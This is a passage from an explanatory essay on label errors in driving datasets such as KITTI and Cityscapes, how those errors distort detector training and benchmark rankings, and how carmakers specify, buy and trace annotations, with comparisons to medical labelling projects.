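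Having one expert label everything hides disagreement without removing it. A single clinician labelled 2,595 skin images for a 2018 contest, and Kentley and colleagues suggest this is why all 23 competing programs did badly. Even complete agreement between experts wouldn't prove they were right, which is why an outside measurement such as the MRI scan is valuable.

### People missing from street scenes

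For driving, the best evidence comes from audits of public datasets. The audits don't establish who drew the original bounding boxes, so they measure the error rates of the datasets, not of crowd workers. However, crowds did much of the rechecking.

In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) rechecked the pedestrian labels in part of KITTI, a collection of street scenes that researchers have used since 2012 to test driving software. Annotators first drew a box around every person they could find. For each box, at least 11 people then answered whether it contained a real human, and at least 11 said what the person was doing. Three of the six researchers worked for Quality Match, a company that checks annotation quality and so benefits when audits find errors.

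The 1,497 pictures had 896 pedestrian labels. The recheck found 228 pedestrians with no label and 156 whose boxes fitted badly. These counts leave out very small pedestrians and regions that KITTI's makers had marked "don't care" because they contained unlabelled objects. When the researchers counted everyone, 683 pedestrians were missing. The strictest count included only large pedestrians on whom the annotators clearly agreed. It found 42 missing, nearly 5% of the number labelled, and 87 with badly fitting boxes.

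A cheaper recheck, which asked 11 people only "Is the object a pedestrian?", introduced more errors than it removed. This is only tentative support for splitting the question in two, because the split version had two other advantages: it collected twice as many answers per box, and the researchers' reference labels came partly from those same answers.

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger audit, in which annotators relabelled all kinds of object in four datasets. The table shows the two that contain street scenes. Percentages are of the number of original labels. "Large and clear" objects are at least 40 pixels tall and have at least 80% support from the annotators.

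| | KITTI | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 39,597 | 62,649 |
| Labels after the audit | 63,348 | 65,856 |
| Missing, any size | 57.4% | 8.4% |
| Missing, large and clear | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| Badly placed, large and clear | 5.5% | 2.1% |
| Wrong class, large and clear | 1.2% | 0.1% |

KITTI looks far worse than Cityscapes if every visible object counts, but slightly better if only large, clear ones do. Much of the gap comes from KITTI's labelling rules, including the "don't care" regions, rather than from careless annotators. Experts who searched a sample of the KITTI pictures estimated that the original labels missed 41.5% of visible objects and that the audit's new labels still missed 11.6%.

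Smaller checks also produce very different totals depending on which errors they cover. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) reports that relabelling 97 KITTI pictures by hand raised the number of boxes from 566 to 955. *AutoVDC* (2025) reports 39 wrong labels in the KITTI test data it used. Its examples are misplaced boxes, boxes around completely hidden objects and wrong classes, all of which a checker can find without searching for unlabelled objects.

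Annotators sometimes miss objects that are neither small nor distant. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) reports errors in 32 of 46 scenes from a public dataset by the ride-hailing company Lyft. In the researchers' own data, annotators had missed a motorcycle close to the self-driving vehicle, and the error got through the first internal audit.

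### How a missing pedestrian affects training and testing

Suppose a set of training pictures contains 1,000 pedestrians, 150 of them half hidden behind vehicles. The annotators label all 850 pedestrians in the open but only 50 of the half-hidden ones. Training then pushes the model towards "person" for those 50 and towards "background" for the other 100, although they look much alike. The model may learn to fail to detect people who step out from behind a van.

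Now suppose the test pictures have the same gaps, with 900 of 1,000 pedestrians labelled. A detector finds 870 of the labelled people and 30 of the unlabelled ones, and mistakes 20 objects for people.

| | According to the test | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians in the pictures | 900 | 1,000 |
| Found | 870 | 900 |
| Missed | 30 (3.3%) | 100 (10%) |
| False alarms | 50 | 20 |

The test leaves out 70 of the 100 misses and counts 30 correct detections as false alarms. A better detector that found 80 of the unlabelled people would seem worse, because the test would count 100 false alarms instead of 50. A team that relied on these scores might choose the more dangerous detector for a car.

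KITTI shows how large such distortions can be. In the 2026 audit, a detector called RT-DETR, trained on KITTI's original labels, scored 78.5 out of 100 against those labels and 27.3 against the new ones. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and moved from fourth to first among six models. Penquitt and colleagues say that rankings stayed largely stable across the four datasets, but the top places on KITTI changed. The models trained on KITTI had evidently learned its annotators' omissions.

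### Boxes in the wrong place

Laser scanners cause another kind of error, which more careful drawing wouldn't prevent. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues, 2026) explains that a rotating scanner typically takes a tenth of a second to sweep the scene. A car travelling at 30 metres per second moves three metres in that time. The dataset gives all the boxes in a sweep a single time, but the scanner may have hit a particular car earlier or later. A box that fits neatly around the laser points may therefore show where the car was at a different moment.

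The researchers, most of whom worked for the truck maker Traton, estimated each vehicle's position from its movement over the whole recording. Some boxes in the datasets they examined, which included two public ones, were up to 2.5 metres out, and the errors were worst for fast-moving vehicles. Correcting the boxes changed models' test scores by more than a new method typically improves on the previous one.

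Ten annotators could fit boxes to the same laser points and agree almost perfectly on the wrong position. The requester has to prevent this by correcting for movement or recording the exact time each box refers to.

### Error rates don't carry over

An error rate measured on one task can't be applied to another, even when the tasks look alike. The two pathologists agreed well on tumour and poorly on immune cells in the same tissue. KITTI and Cityscapes both contain street scenes, but which has more missing labels depends on object size.

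The effect of a suggested answer varies just as much. For the 2026 audit, Penquitt and colleagues compared labels from annotators who saw a suggested class with labels from annotators who didn't. The suggestion raised that class's average share of the answers by 17 percentage points for kitchen objects, but produced no such increase for KITTI's street objects.

A carmaker can therefore infer very little about a supplier's accuracy on pedestrians at night from its 98% accuracy on cars in daylight. The carmaker needs reference labels for night-time pedestrians, and needs to search the images for people the supplier didn't box.

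### How carmakers specify and buy labels

Carmakers find it difficult to say what they want from annotators. Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues interviewed 19 people at three carmakers, a supplier and an annotation company for *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023). One interviewee described customers' requirements as abstract demands to "never miss a single pedestrian, ever". Nobody can write labelling instructions from that alone, because it leaves out how far away the pedestrian is and how much of them is visible.

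The interviewees worried more about consistent labels than about exact box edges. One said it was easy to fuss over a box that was two pixels off, but the bigger problem was that hundreds of annotators had read the specification differently and put the same kind of object in different classes. Another didn't know whether annotators should guess in doubtful cases or mark them as unclear. Some projects set a time limit, such as 20 seconds per picture.

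Buyers often can't tell how reliable the labels are. Heyn and colleagues found that a company needs a description of the annotation process to judge a subcontractor's labels. Some carmakers have responded by working more closely with suppliers. One interviewee's company turned down the cheapest bidder and chose one that would discuss and change plans without renegotiating the contract each time.

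Later interviews suggest that these problems persist. For *RE for AI in Practice*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people from companies and research organisations between September 2024 and February 2025. Interviewees described annotators who skipped rare cases to meet quotas and a team that cut its manual checks from 10% of labels to 5%. Some teams hadn't settled whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. One interviewee said that fixing errors caused by a tight budget cost three times as much as labelling properly in the first place. These are individual accounts, and neither study measured how many wrong labels resulted.

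### What safety standards ask for

According to Saeeda and colleagues, companies combine their own rules with several standards, including ISO 26262 on the safety of vehicle electronics, ISO/IEC 5259 on data quality for machine learning, and IEEE P2801 on datasets for medical AI. The two sectors therefore draw on some of the same guidance.

Heyn and colleagues explain that most vehicle safety standards, including ISO 26262, rely on a company showing that it followed sound processes. The company sets this out in a safety case, a documented argument that the product is safe enough. The researchers argue that the safety case should explain how annotators made the labels, because labels affect how the software behaves. One interviewee expected business partners to ask for "all the documentation and traceability".

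But a company can document its process fully and still have bad labels. Heyn and colleagues found no common way of specifying annotations, and a supplier said that carmakers wanted clearer quality measures, which suppliers struggled to define. Saeeda and colleagues recommend identifying which data faults would create an unacceptable risk before writing the labelling rules around them. A missed ambulance would then matter more than a loose box around a parked car. Such rules are more useful than a single accuracy target, which a supplier could meet by labelling the easy objects well.

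### Who can trace a label to its maker?

The table compares the medical studies with the usual practice that carmakers and their suppliers described.

| | Medical studies | Commercial driving projects |
|---|---|---|
| Who labels | Students, trainees and app users; specialists supply reference labels | Mostly annotators without specialist knowledge, often at outside companies |
| Who checks | Senior clinicians correct the labels, or researchers compare them with expert votes | Supervisors or quality staff check some of the labels; the buyer relies on the supplier's account |
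| Who can trace a label | The researchers, who can link answers to participants | The supplier, if it kept records; the buyer may not be able to |

The comparison makes medicine look better than it is, because research teams have reason to record who did what. People who download medical data usually know less, and most organisers of the imaging contests mentioned earlier hadn't published their labelling instructions. Even in the skin study, app users didn't have to give their occupation.

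In the breast cancer project, twenty medical students and recent graduates outlined the tissue, asked questions in a shared chat and sent their work to senior pathologists, who corrected it over several rounds. The project kept both the original and corrected outlines and recorded who had drawn each one. With these records, López-Pérez and colleagues could train a model on the uncorrected labels while estimating how reliable each annotator was on each type of tissue. The model did about as well as a similar one trained on the corrected labels, so a future project might need less of the pathologists' time.

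Driving companies have sometimes lost this kind of information. One person told Saeeda and colleagues that their team couldn't trace which version of the annotations had caused which problem, and wanted a record of the rules each batch had followed. Heyn and colleagues also warn that using crowd workers can obscure the annotation process. If a company discovers that some annotators didn't count construction workers as pedestrians, and it has good records, it can relabel only those annotators' batches. Without those records, it has to search every picture for unlabelled construction workers.
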